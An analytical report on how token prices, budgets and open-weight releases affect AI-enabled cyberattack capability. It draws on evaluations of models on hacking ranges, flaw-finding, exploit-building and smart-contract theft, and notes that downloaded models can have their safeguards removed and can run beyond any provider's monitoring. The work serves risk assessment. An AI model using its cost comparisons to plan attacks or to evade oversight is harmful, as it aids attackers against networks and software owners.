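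Price hardly delayed access to this capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the task every time, but a later model could do it for a few hundred dollars, so the task became possible for $500 as soon as it became possible at all. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not necessarily have got the same result. The obstacle for them was the safeguards, since many could have afforded the tokens.

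Much smaller sums can matter on easier tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave agents up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with three attempts at each challenge. It also calculated how many of those attempts succeeded for less than $0.80. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 55.6% to 74.4%, and that of the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 rose only from 91.5% to 94.0%, because it had already solved most challenges within the lower limit.

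As with METR's curves, the agents didn't know about the lower limit and might have done better on $0.80 if they had.

DeepSeek's extra successes were expensive compared with its first ones. It spent $30.43 to get 89 successes under the lower limit and $48.88 to get 101 under the higher one. That is an average of 34 cents per success in the first case and 48 cents in the second, but the 12 extra successes cost $1.54 each. (Kassianik and colleagues give higher averages, $1.03 and $1.45. They seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds by the number of challenges solved in one. If the costs covered only one round, Opus 4.8 would have spent an average of $2.43 per attempt, which is more than the limit.)

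Extra spending helped less on defensive tasks. Kassianik and colleagues tested agents on questions that require investigating an attack using a company's security logs. When they doubled DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finding the right evidence early mattered more than searching for longer. This is weak evidence about defense in general, because the questions come from one old public dataset and some models could answer some of them without seeing the logs.

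### Why cost per success falls and then rises

Irregular has proposed using cost per success (the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate) to judge whether an attack is economically feasible.

With a very low token limit, almost every attempt runs out of tokens before making much progress, so the cost per success is high. Raising the limit lets more attempts finish, and the cost per success falls. Beyond some point it rises again, because most of the attempts still running have made a fatal mistake or face a problem the model can't solve, and the extra tokens only prolong them. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

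AISI illustrates the importance of large budgets with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million, which could be enough to take it across a capability threshold. If every attempt uses its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens (2 ÷ 0.05) at the smaller limit and 167 million (50 ÷ 0.30) at the larger. The success rate is six times as high with the larger limit, but each success takes about four times as many tokens.

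Drawing a curve through these two points shows where the dip would be. AISI found that each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 5% to 30% over a 25-fold increase in budget means 5.4 points per doubling, which gives:

| Token limit | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
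| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

A limit of about 3 million tokens requires the fewest tokens per success, although more than nine attempts in ten fail at that limit. Successful attempts actually stop early, as soon as they succeed. On this curve, accounting for the tokens this saves lowers the average at the 50-million limit from 167 million to about 129 million tokens per success and hardly changes the average at the lower limits.

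A fraudster with thousands of possible targets would do best near the bottom of the dip and could move on after each failure. Someone who wants to break into one particular network cares more about the success rate and might pay for 50 million tokens. The best budget for a given model therefore depends on the attacker. Testers who want to find the most a model can do also need to spend well past the dip, even though each additional success there is poor value.

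Averages like these can mislead when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose that AISI's illustrative model faces 20 tasks and always gets the same result on each. With 2 million tokens it solves one, and with 50 million it solves six. The overall success rates are again 5% and 30%, but no single task costs what the average says:

| | Limit of 2 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
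| All 20 tasks together | 40 million per success | 167 million per success |
| The easiest task | 2 million at most | 2 million at most |
| Each of the next five | Never solved | 50 million at most |
| Each of the other 14 | Never solved | Never solved |

(The totals in the first row assume that every attempt uses its full budget, while the second row allows the agent to stop when it succeeds.)

On average, small budgets seem to be the better value, but they are useless for the five middle tasks. If one of those five is the dangerous one, using the 40 million figure is worse than having no figure. The 8% of AISI's real tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens are like these five. Averages can also hide declines. AISI found that newer models did worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

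### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker with 50 million tokens could make one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, while the long attempt would succeed 30% of the time. In the example with 20 fixed tasks, the short attempts would solve only one task, no matter how many the attacker made.

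McFadyen and colleagues tested this trade-off on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity by splitting a fixed total budget into ten separate attempts. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. These are the average results at the largest budgets they tested:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts start to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
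| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget helped once each attempt had enough tokens to make real progress. A medical answer needs very few tokens, so ten attempts beat one even on a small budget. For software repairs, ten attempts were better only when they had more than 2 million tokens each. The advantage was smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did slightly better with a single long attempt.

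No equivalent test has been published for cyber tasks, but the command-line tasks are probably the closest. If hacking is similar, short attempts should work well on simple targets and fail on a cyber range like The Last Ones, where a full solution needs 30 million tokens and even 10 million is far too few.

Hackers can usually tell which attempt worked, but a failed attempt on a real network might alert its owner, who could then fix the weakness before another attempt succeeds. None of these experiments measures this risk, which could make cheap repeated attempts much less useful against a closely monitored target than the results suggest.

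### Little evidence on biology

AISI's budget experiments don't test help with biological weapons, and there seem to be no comparable published experiments that do. The nearest evidence is from HealthBench, where an agent gives medical advice without using tools. Scores for all six models McFadyen and colleagues tested leveled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average.

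AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. Planning biology experiments may therefore be closer to HealthBench than to hacking in how much it gains from extra tokens, because the experiments can take days or weeks to give a result. Using design software or analyzing genetic data gives a model quick feedback, so those tasks could easily benefit from larger budgets. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions but no tools, also rose by about 12 points when models had more than the usual budget. The gain was nearly twice as large when the models learned after each answer whether it was right.

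A novice may not get the large gain from repeated attempts on HealthBench either. Generating ten answers raises the chance that at least one is good, but the novice still has to identify it. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a model could do much of the choosing on some benchmarks. This is untested for dangerous biology, and the result would affect how much a bigger inference budget would help someone without training.

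## Cheap and expensive models compared on the same security tasks

Someone who can't afford a long run on an expensive model can switch to a cheaper one. In July 2026, cheap open-weight models could do many of the same hacking tasks as closed models released a few months earlier, for between about half and one-seventieth of the price. The open-weight models did worse on long attacks.

### Four to seven months behind

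AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks and looked for closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts that model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's US counterpart.)

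On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It did as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore probably longer than seven months, the top of AISI's range.

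AISI also compared costs at the developers' own prices:

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Run of 100 million tokens | Average task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

GLM-5.2 completed the shared tasks at 40% of the cost of a model four months older. At that pace, the cost would fall 15-fold in a year, close to Emberson and Roodman's average of 13. V4-Pro was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. But the tasks that both models always solve are the easy ones, so the savings may be smaller on harder tasks.

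The $1.19 cost of the run depends on an unusually low price for cached input. CAISI (2026) recorded V4-Pro's prices in May as $1.74 per million tokens of fresh input, $3.48 for output and $0.0145 for cached input. The fresh-input and output prices are about a third and a seventh of Opus 4.6's, which is too small a gap to explain a 71-fold difference in cost. At those prices, 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45 even if they had all come from the cache, so DeepSeek had presumably cut its prices again by July. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts and warns that real costs may differ. Someone who rents chips to avoid the developer's oversight might pay much more than $1.19.

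V4-Pro's cost advantage also looks smaller against a cheap closed model. CAISI compared it on seven benchmarks with GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar overall ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. So most of the cost gap between V4-Pro and Opus probably has little to do with open weights, since Opus was an expensive way to get that level of ability.

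### What $85 buys

An attacker could run V4-Pro on The Last Ones about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If every run had an independent chance of success, V4-Pro would be the better buy whenever its success rate was more than 1/71 of Opus's. A success rate of 0.85% would be enough against a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

But an attack is a chain of steps, and the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Suppose a model that costs $1.19 per run always gets through 31 of the 32 steps, and only one step gives it trouble:

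| Chance of passing the hard step | Chance of at least one success in 71 runs | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | $12 |
| 1% | 51% | $119 |
| 0.1% | 7% | $1,190 |
| 0% | 0% | Infinite |

A model that always stalls at the same step is in the bottom row, because each new run stops in the same place.

AISI can't tell from its results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. In the second case, the stalling point would probably vary from run to run, and repeated runs would help more. Ten runs per model are too few to settle this, because a model with a 1% chance of success per run would fail all ten about 90% of the time. Running V4-Pro 71 times would cost no more than a single Opus run and would better test what a person with $85 could do.

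The $85 did not buy a complete attack either, since no model had finished the range before Mythos Preview.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, a month after GLM-5.2, got past the stall at step 11. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the range in one run out of ten. One success gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, but it shows that repeated runs can work.

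Irregular also tested Kimi K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model with a verified success on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero on these scenarios. Kimi K3 had no verified success on a harder set that involves finding flaws in real software. Irregular thinks open-weight models now trail more in reliability over long tasks than in security knowledge.

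In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new ranges with stronger security measures than The Last Ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5 came out. On one of the ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference is far too small to show which model is better.

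Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost of a successful run at about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker who succeeded in 3 runs out of 10 would spend about $140 per success.

AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, using an Epoch AI index that combines many security benchmarks. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished Zero Energy, which the two GPT-6 models had solved.

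At $140 per success, price is not much of a barrier. Someone with a few hundred dollars who was blocked from using the closed models had to wait for the weights to be released, but not for the price to fall.

### Recognizing a flaw and finding one

Attackers also need software flaws to exploit, and it is less clear how well cheap models can find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected partners, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting such flaws. Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this skill was already available cheaply. Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws.

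Fort gave eight cheap models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, along with notes on what the function did. All eight recognized the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the code had been fixed. Fort ran six models three times each on the fixed version, and 12 of the 18 answers wrongly reported a flaw. At that error rate, a search through 1,000 functions, only one of them flawed, would produce over 600 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because a fixed function looks more like flawed code than most sound code does.

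Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much it helps to be shown the right function. For Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for the same two flaws, with eight runs each. These are the runs in which a model named the right function as its main finding:

| | Given the whole file | Given only the relevant function |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD flaw | 2 of 40 | At least 31 of 40 |
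| OpenBSD flaw | 1 of 40 | At least 30 of 40 |

(The right-hand figures are minimums because Semgrep's tables and text don't quite agree. They also include at least one run in which DeepSeek R1 described the flaw and then called the code safe.)

Narrowing the search raised the success rate about 20-fold. Even the whole-file test made the task much easier, since an attacker would not know which file to look in. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also did badly on whole files, and the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-plus did about as well as they did, so the 20-fold difference is not evidence that expensive models are better at searching. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview.

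Fort replied in *System Over Model* with a scanner that runs a cheap model on every file several times, first to describe the code, then to look for flaws, then to check the findings. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the whole file and wrongly reported it in the fixed version in only 1 of 18. This is much better than Semgrep's result, though Fort designed the scanner after the flaw was public. The test cases did not include the OpenBSD flaw. Of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in the encryption library OpenSSL, the scanner reliably detected only a handful.

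Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano. It produced hundreds of candidates, and Fort examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, unfixed bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Together, this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the test runs cost less than $100 in model usage.

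AISLE, Semgrep and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in this dispute. AISLE benefits if the system around a model matters more than the model, and Semgrep benefits if the key step is picking out suspicious code, which its tools do. Anthropic benefits if its model looks exceptional. Still, AISLE's and Semgrep's results are fairly consistent. Cheap models can recognize many flaws once something else has narrowed the search, and a purpose-built scanner can do part of that work.

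### What Anthropic paid to find flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's own costs in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000.

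The cost per finding depends on which findings the searcher can use. If the OpenBSD search produced 40 findings, each cost up to $500. For someone who could use only the most serious one, the cost would be the whole $20,000.

The $100 cost of Fort's method excludes the time people spend checking the results, so the method is not necessarily 200 times cheaper. Suppose the scanner leaves 300 candidates, and an expert who charges $120 an hour needs an hour for each. Checking them all would cost $36,000, more than Anthropic's total bill for OpenBSD. Checking only the top 40 would cost $4,800 but miss any real flaw lower on the list. Mythos Preview's reports also needed checking, but they seem to have been more dependable. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

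Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more because they searched more. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantages in this kind of work are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

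### The cost of a successful theft

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, so testers can compare the cost of an attack directly with what it would earn. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and simulated all the attacks.

- Cost of the whole search: $3,476, or $1.22 per contract
- Contracts successfully attacked: 2
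- Cost per successful attack: $1,738
- Average revenue per successful attack: $1,847
- Average profit: $109

With so thin a margin, price matters a great deal. If GPT-5 had cost 7% more, the search would have lost money.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how many tokens four generations of Claude models needed for a successful attack. The median fell by 70.2% in under six months, though a chart caption in the same study gives 65.8%. These figures don't include changes in token prices. If the cost of the whole search had fallen by 70.2%, each success would have cost $518 and the average profit would have been $1,329, about 12 times the actual figure. The real gain would probably be smaller, because nearly all the money went on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing, and those runs may not have become shorter at the same rate.

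For valuable targets, the price of the model hardly matters. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) tested Claude models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only model to succeed on all 12. An attacker with a choice of models would pay much more per token for that result. Cheap models are more useful for searching thousands of small targets, where a few cents per run can determine whether the search is profitable.

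### Which parts of an attack have become cheap

After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something harmful. Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead in building exploits than in finding flaws. Cheng and colleagues report results on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview built exploits that took full control of that software for 21 of them. No other model built one with the same setup, although one model built two with its own special software. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 built none for the 41 flaws.

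The cost of these exploits was moderate for anyone with access to the right model. Carlini and colleagues describe two that Mythos Preview built from known Linux flaws, each in less than a day, one for less than $1,000 and the other for less than $2,000. A few months earlier, Opus 4.6 had almost never succeeded at such work, so paying for more runs would not have produced the same result.

The published tests suggest roughly these costs for different parts of an attack:

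| Part of an attack | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a simple flaw in a chosen function | Small open-weight models | Less than a cent |
| Scanning a large codebase for candidates | GPT-5.4-nano | Less than $100, plus expert checking |
| Finding a serious new flaw in well-tested software | Mythos Preview | Up to $20,000 |
| Building an exploit for a known flaw in Linux | Mythos Preview | $1,000 to $2,000 |
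| Attacking a small simulated company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About $140 per success |
| Attacking the better-defended Zero Energy network | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 for a typical run |

The tasks in the rows are not equally difficult, and the two network attacks took place in simulations. The exploit costs cover two chosen successes and leave out failed attempts at other flaws.

Models that anyone can download can now recognize flaws and attack weakly defended networks cheaply. The tokens for a search cost little, but someone still has to tell real flaws from false alarms, which a novice can't do. The strongest evidence for a gap that money could not close comes from building exploits for well-protected software, where open-weight models were still failing in July 2026. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Kimi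 K3.1 Pro's results on simulated networks suggest that the early end of that range was realistic for network attacks, but they don't show whether the model can build exploits for a modern browser.

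## How cheaper models reach more people

A few hundred dollars now pays for a successful attack on a small simulated network, so for many people the price of tokens matters less than how they get hold of a model. In late 2026 there were four main routes:

| Route | Who can use it | Cost | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per token for a closed model | Anyone with an account and a means of payment | $0.10 to $10 per million input tokens | The developer | The developer |
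| Free tier or flat subscription | Anyone with an account | Nothing to $200 a month | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model on a company's servers | Customers of any host | Nothing to a few dollars per million tokens | The host | Only that host |
| Open-weight model on one's own computer | Anyone with the hardware and some skill | Under $2,500 for a graphics card in 2025 | Nobody | Nobody |

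Small closed models can be good at dangerous work. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, the mid-range Terra and the small Luna) got much better at exploiting software flaws when they reasoned for longer. But OpenAI can still block their misuse.

Free tiers let people get a few answers without paying. Free ChatGPT users can run Terra in two of OpenAI's work and coding tools, although developers pay $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for it. Subscriptions give heavier users a discount. The blogger dshr (2026) quotes an estimate that a $200 monthly subscription buys tokens with a list price of up to $8,000 from Anthropic and up to $14,000 from OpenAI. According to Alderson's *The summer of open weights*, Meta charges customers who let it train on their data $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens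 for Muse Spark 1.2, instead of $1.25 and $4.25. Because this discount requires sharing data with Meta, it is a poor option for anyone who wants to hide what they are doing.

Hosts of open-weight models can also watch for misuse, though some promise to keep no records. A customer who loses one account can go to another host. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, grew from 78 providers to 131 in a year, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Some hosted copies cost nothing. In early December, a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth by weekly tokens in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

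Someone who runs a model at home has no provider at all, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

### The price cuts of 2026

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut Terra's price by 20% and left the price of Sol, the strongest of the three, unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts Luna's cost per task at roughly 6% of what similar performance cost a year earlier. The cost therefore fell about 17-fold, a little faster than Emberson and Roodman's average of 13-fold.

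*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists later cuts by date. On September 1, Anthropic cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 with Fable 5.1. On September 22, OpenAI replaced Luna with GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5, with a larger cut for cached input.

The quickest drop was at the top of the range. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at $10 and $50, and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 at $2 and $10. Woolf found the two comparable in use. For work where that is true, a misuser who could almost afford Astra would have had to wait only 26 days for a comparable model at a fifth of the price.

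Closed models mostly get cheaper through the release of new models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models daily from late August to mid-November. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones, probably because competing hosts undercut each other. The hosts also put prices back up, and four in ten of all changes restored an earlier price.

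Zhu's price index ends in July, so it misses nearly all of this.

### What firms pay per token

The average price that buyers actually paid also fell:

- Ramp, which manages company spending, recorded a 48% fall between late February and October in what US businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*.
- An index from the data company Silicon Data, which gives more weight to heavily used models, fell 54% from late May, to less than $1 per million tokens.
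- On a gateway run by the software company Vercel, the cost per token in the fall was 57% below its April level, by the figures that Woolf reproduces.
- On OpenRouter, the average price fell 84% between early January and late November.

These averages exaggerate how much cheaper any particular ability became. OpenRouter reports that fresh input costs about 8 times as much as cached input, and output about 28 times as much. Suppose a chat's tokens are 75% fresh input and 25% output, while an agent's are 90% cached input, 9% fresh input and 1% output. If a cached token costs 1 unit, the average token costs 13 units in the chat and 1.9 for the agent. A customer who switched from chats to agents would pay almost seven times less per token on average, even if the price of each type of token stayed the same.

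Usage did shift toward agents, whose share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. Between January and November, the price paid per million tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.12 for agent accounts and from $0.82 to $0.41 for accounts that behave like people typing. The second decline is probably closer to the change in price for the same kind of use, although those customers may have changed models too.

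*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the most advanced models' share of use among Ramp's business customers fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. A firm that moves routine work to a weaker model lowers the average price paid, but does not make any model cheaper for anyone else.

### Competition, efficiency and subsidy

List prices did fall steeply, and people in the industry give three explanations.

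There is a strong case that competition drove the price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Woolf notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the 80% cut. Customers can also change models by editing one setting. But only 3.6% of the businesses in Ramp's data used any open-weight or Chinese models, so for those businesses the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic probably mattered at least as much.

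OpenAI attributes this to efficiency gains. It used Sol to rewrite some of the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20%, and to make token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those gains are separate, together they cut costs by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70). The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) also describes earlier, secret optimizations that cut inference costs by more than half. Including a halving brings the total reduction to 65%, still short of 80%, and Luna's launch price may already have reflected those earlier savings.

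OpenAI may still be selling Luna at a profit. Suppose serving Luna originally cost 40% of its launch price. With all of these savings, it would now cost 14%, less than the 20% OpenAI now charges. With only the 30% saving, it would cost 28%, and OpenAI would lose money on every token. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to determine whether it makes a profit.

Subsidies are hardest to judge in flat-rate subscriptions. dshr assumes that list prices at least cover costs, and concludes that OpenAI subsidizes its heaviest subscribers up to 70-fold, since they can use $14,000 of tokens at list price for $200 a month. Codesota (2026) starts from the same ratio but assumes that the $200 covers the cost of serving those tokens. Serving would then cost at most 1.4% of the list price, leaving a margin of at least 98.6% on tokens sold at that price. Neither assumption is well supported. If serving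 costs 20% of the list price, a subscriber who uses all $14,000 costs OpenAI $2,800 a month, while one who uses $1,000 costs the $200 they pay. OpenAI could then lose heavily on a few subscribers and still profit from subscriptions overall if most subscribers use little.

In March, May Habib, head of the AI company Writer, predicted in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) that developers would have to raise prices once they went public. Prices fell over the following months, but Anthropic had not gone public by October, so the prediction is unresolved.

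### If companies stopped selling at a loss

Savings from better software and chips would remain if subsidies ended. The best available guide to their size is still the trend in open-weight prices, which fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year for a given score in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Even that trend may partly reflect subsidies, because Roytburg reports that Chinese developers are fighting their own price war.

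Open-weight models also limit how far the price of an existing ability can rise. If OpenAI raised the price of a small model back to $1 and $6, customers could move to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which launched in April at $0.14 and $0.28. If DeepSeek then raised its own price, other hosts could still serve the same weights for what the hardware costs them. A return to profitable pricing would therefore mostly affect abilities that no open-weight model has yet, and open-weight models gain those within months.

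Heavy users of flat subscriptions would lose the most if they had to pay list prices, with the heaviest $200 subscriber paying 70 times as much. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would take about 20 months to return to the subscription level, and at 4.7-fold a year about 33 months. That would be a serious setback for anyone running agents around the clock. Someone who needs a handful of answers would hardly notice, because those answers cost cents even without a free tier.

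### Who holds the cheap end

Open-weight models dominated the cheaper part of Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA frontier in November 2025. Ten months later, Tabarrok argued that the "open-model threat" is smaller than it looks because the leading developers' models are also quickly getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Tabarrok's example was GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model.

Prices moved in Tabarrok's favor during 2026. This table applies the invented agent's mix of tokens to the list prices that Woolf gives:

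| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | 24 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the July cut | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 4.8 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 2.3 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (April price) | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 1.8 cents |

In three months, OpenAI's small model went from 13 times the price of DeepSeek's to about 1.3 times. Open-weight models are no longer the only cheap ones. The comparison doesn't account for quality or the number of tokens each model needs, so it can't show which is cheaper for a given task.

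Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that their tokens cost, on average, roughly eight times as much or more.

Other data give very different shares. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models reached 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, their first majority there. OpenRouter attracts people who want open-weight models, while Ramp's 3.6% is a share of businesses, not tokens. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". None of them counts people, and one busy agent can use more tokens in an hour than a casual user does in a year.

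Tabarrok doesn't define the threat, but the argument seems to be about business, and as a business argument it is good. If a closed model does the same work for the same money, fewer customers have a reason to leave. The customers who stay are also using a service whose developer can see misuse and stop it. A price cut on Luna therefore widens monitored access, while a price cut on DeepSeek V4 Flash widens access that no single company can monitor or withdraw.

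For misuse, the argument is much weaker. Someone planning a crime has a reason to prefer an unmonitored model even when it costs more, and at 1.8 cents per million tokens the difference is trivial. Cheap closed models don't take open-weight ones off the market, and a cheaper Luna doesn't directly change the quality or price of the best unmonitored model, which are what matter to this person. Low prices might do so indirectly by leaving open-weight developers with too little revenue to keep releasing new models, but there is no sign of that yet.

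### On one's own computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single high-end gaming graphics card catch up to the best performance available anywhere within 6 to 12 months. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then sold for under $2,500 and can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. For example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier. Small models may lag further behind in practice than benchmarks imply.

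Epoch AI's newer estimate, which covers open-weight models of any size, is that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index of many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months.

The models that set this pace don't fit on a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need 44 of them, which would cost about $110,000 at the 2025 price. Small models have improved too. Intelligibberish's *Open Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026) lists a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair,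 for Qwen 3.6 27B, which runs on one older card. But DeepSeek V4 Flash needed at least 33 gigabytes, slightly more than the RTX 5090 has.

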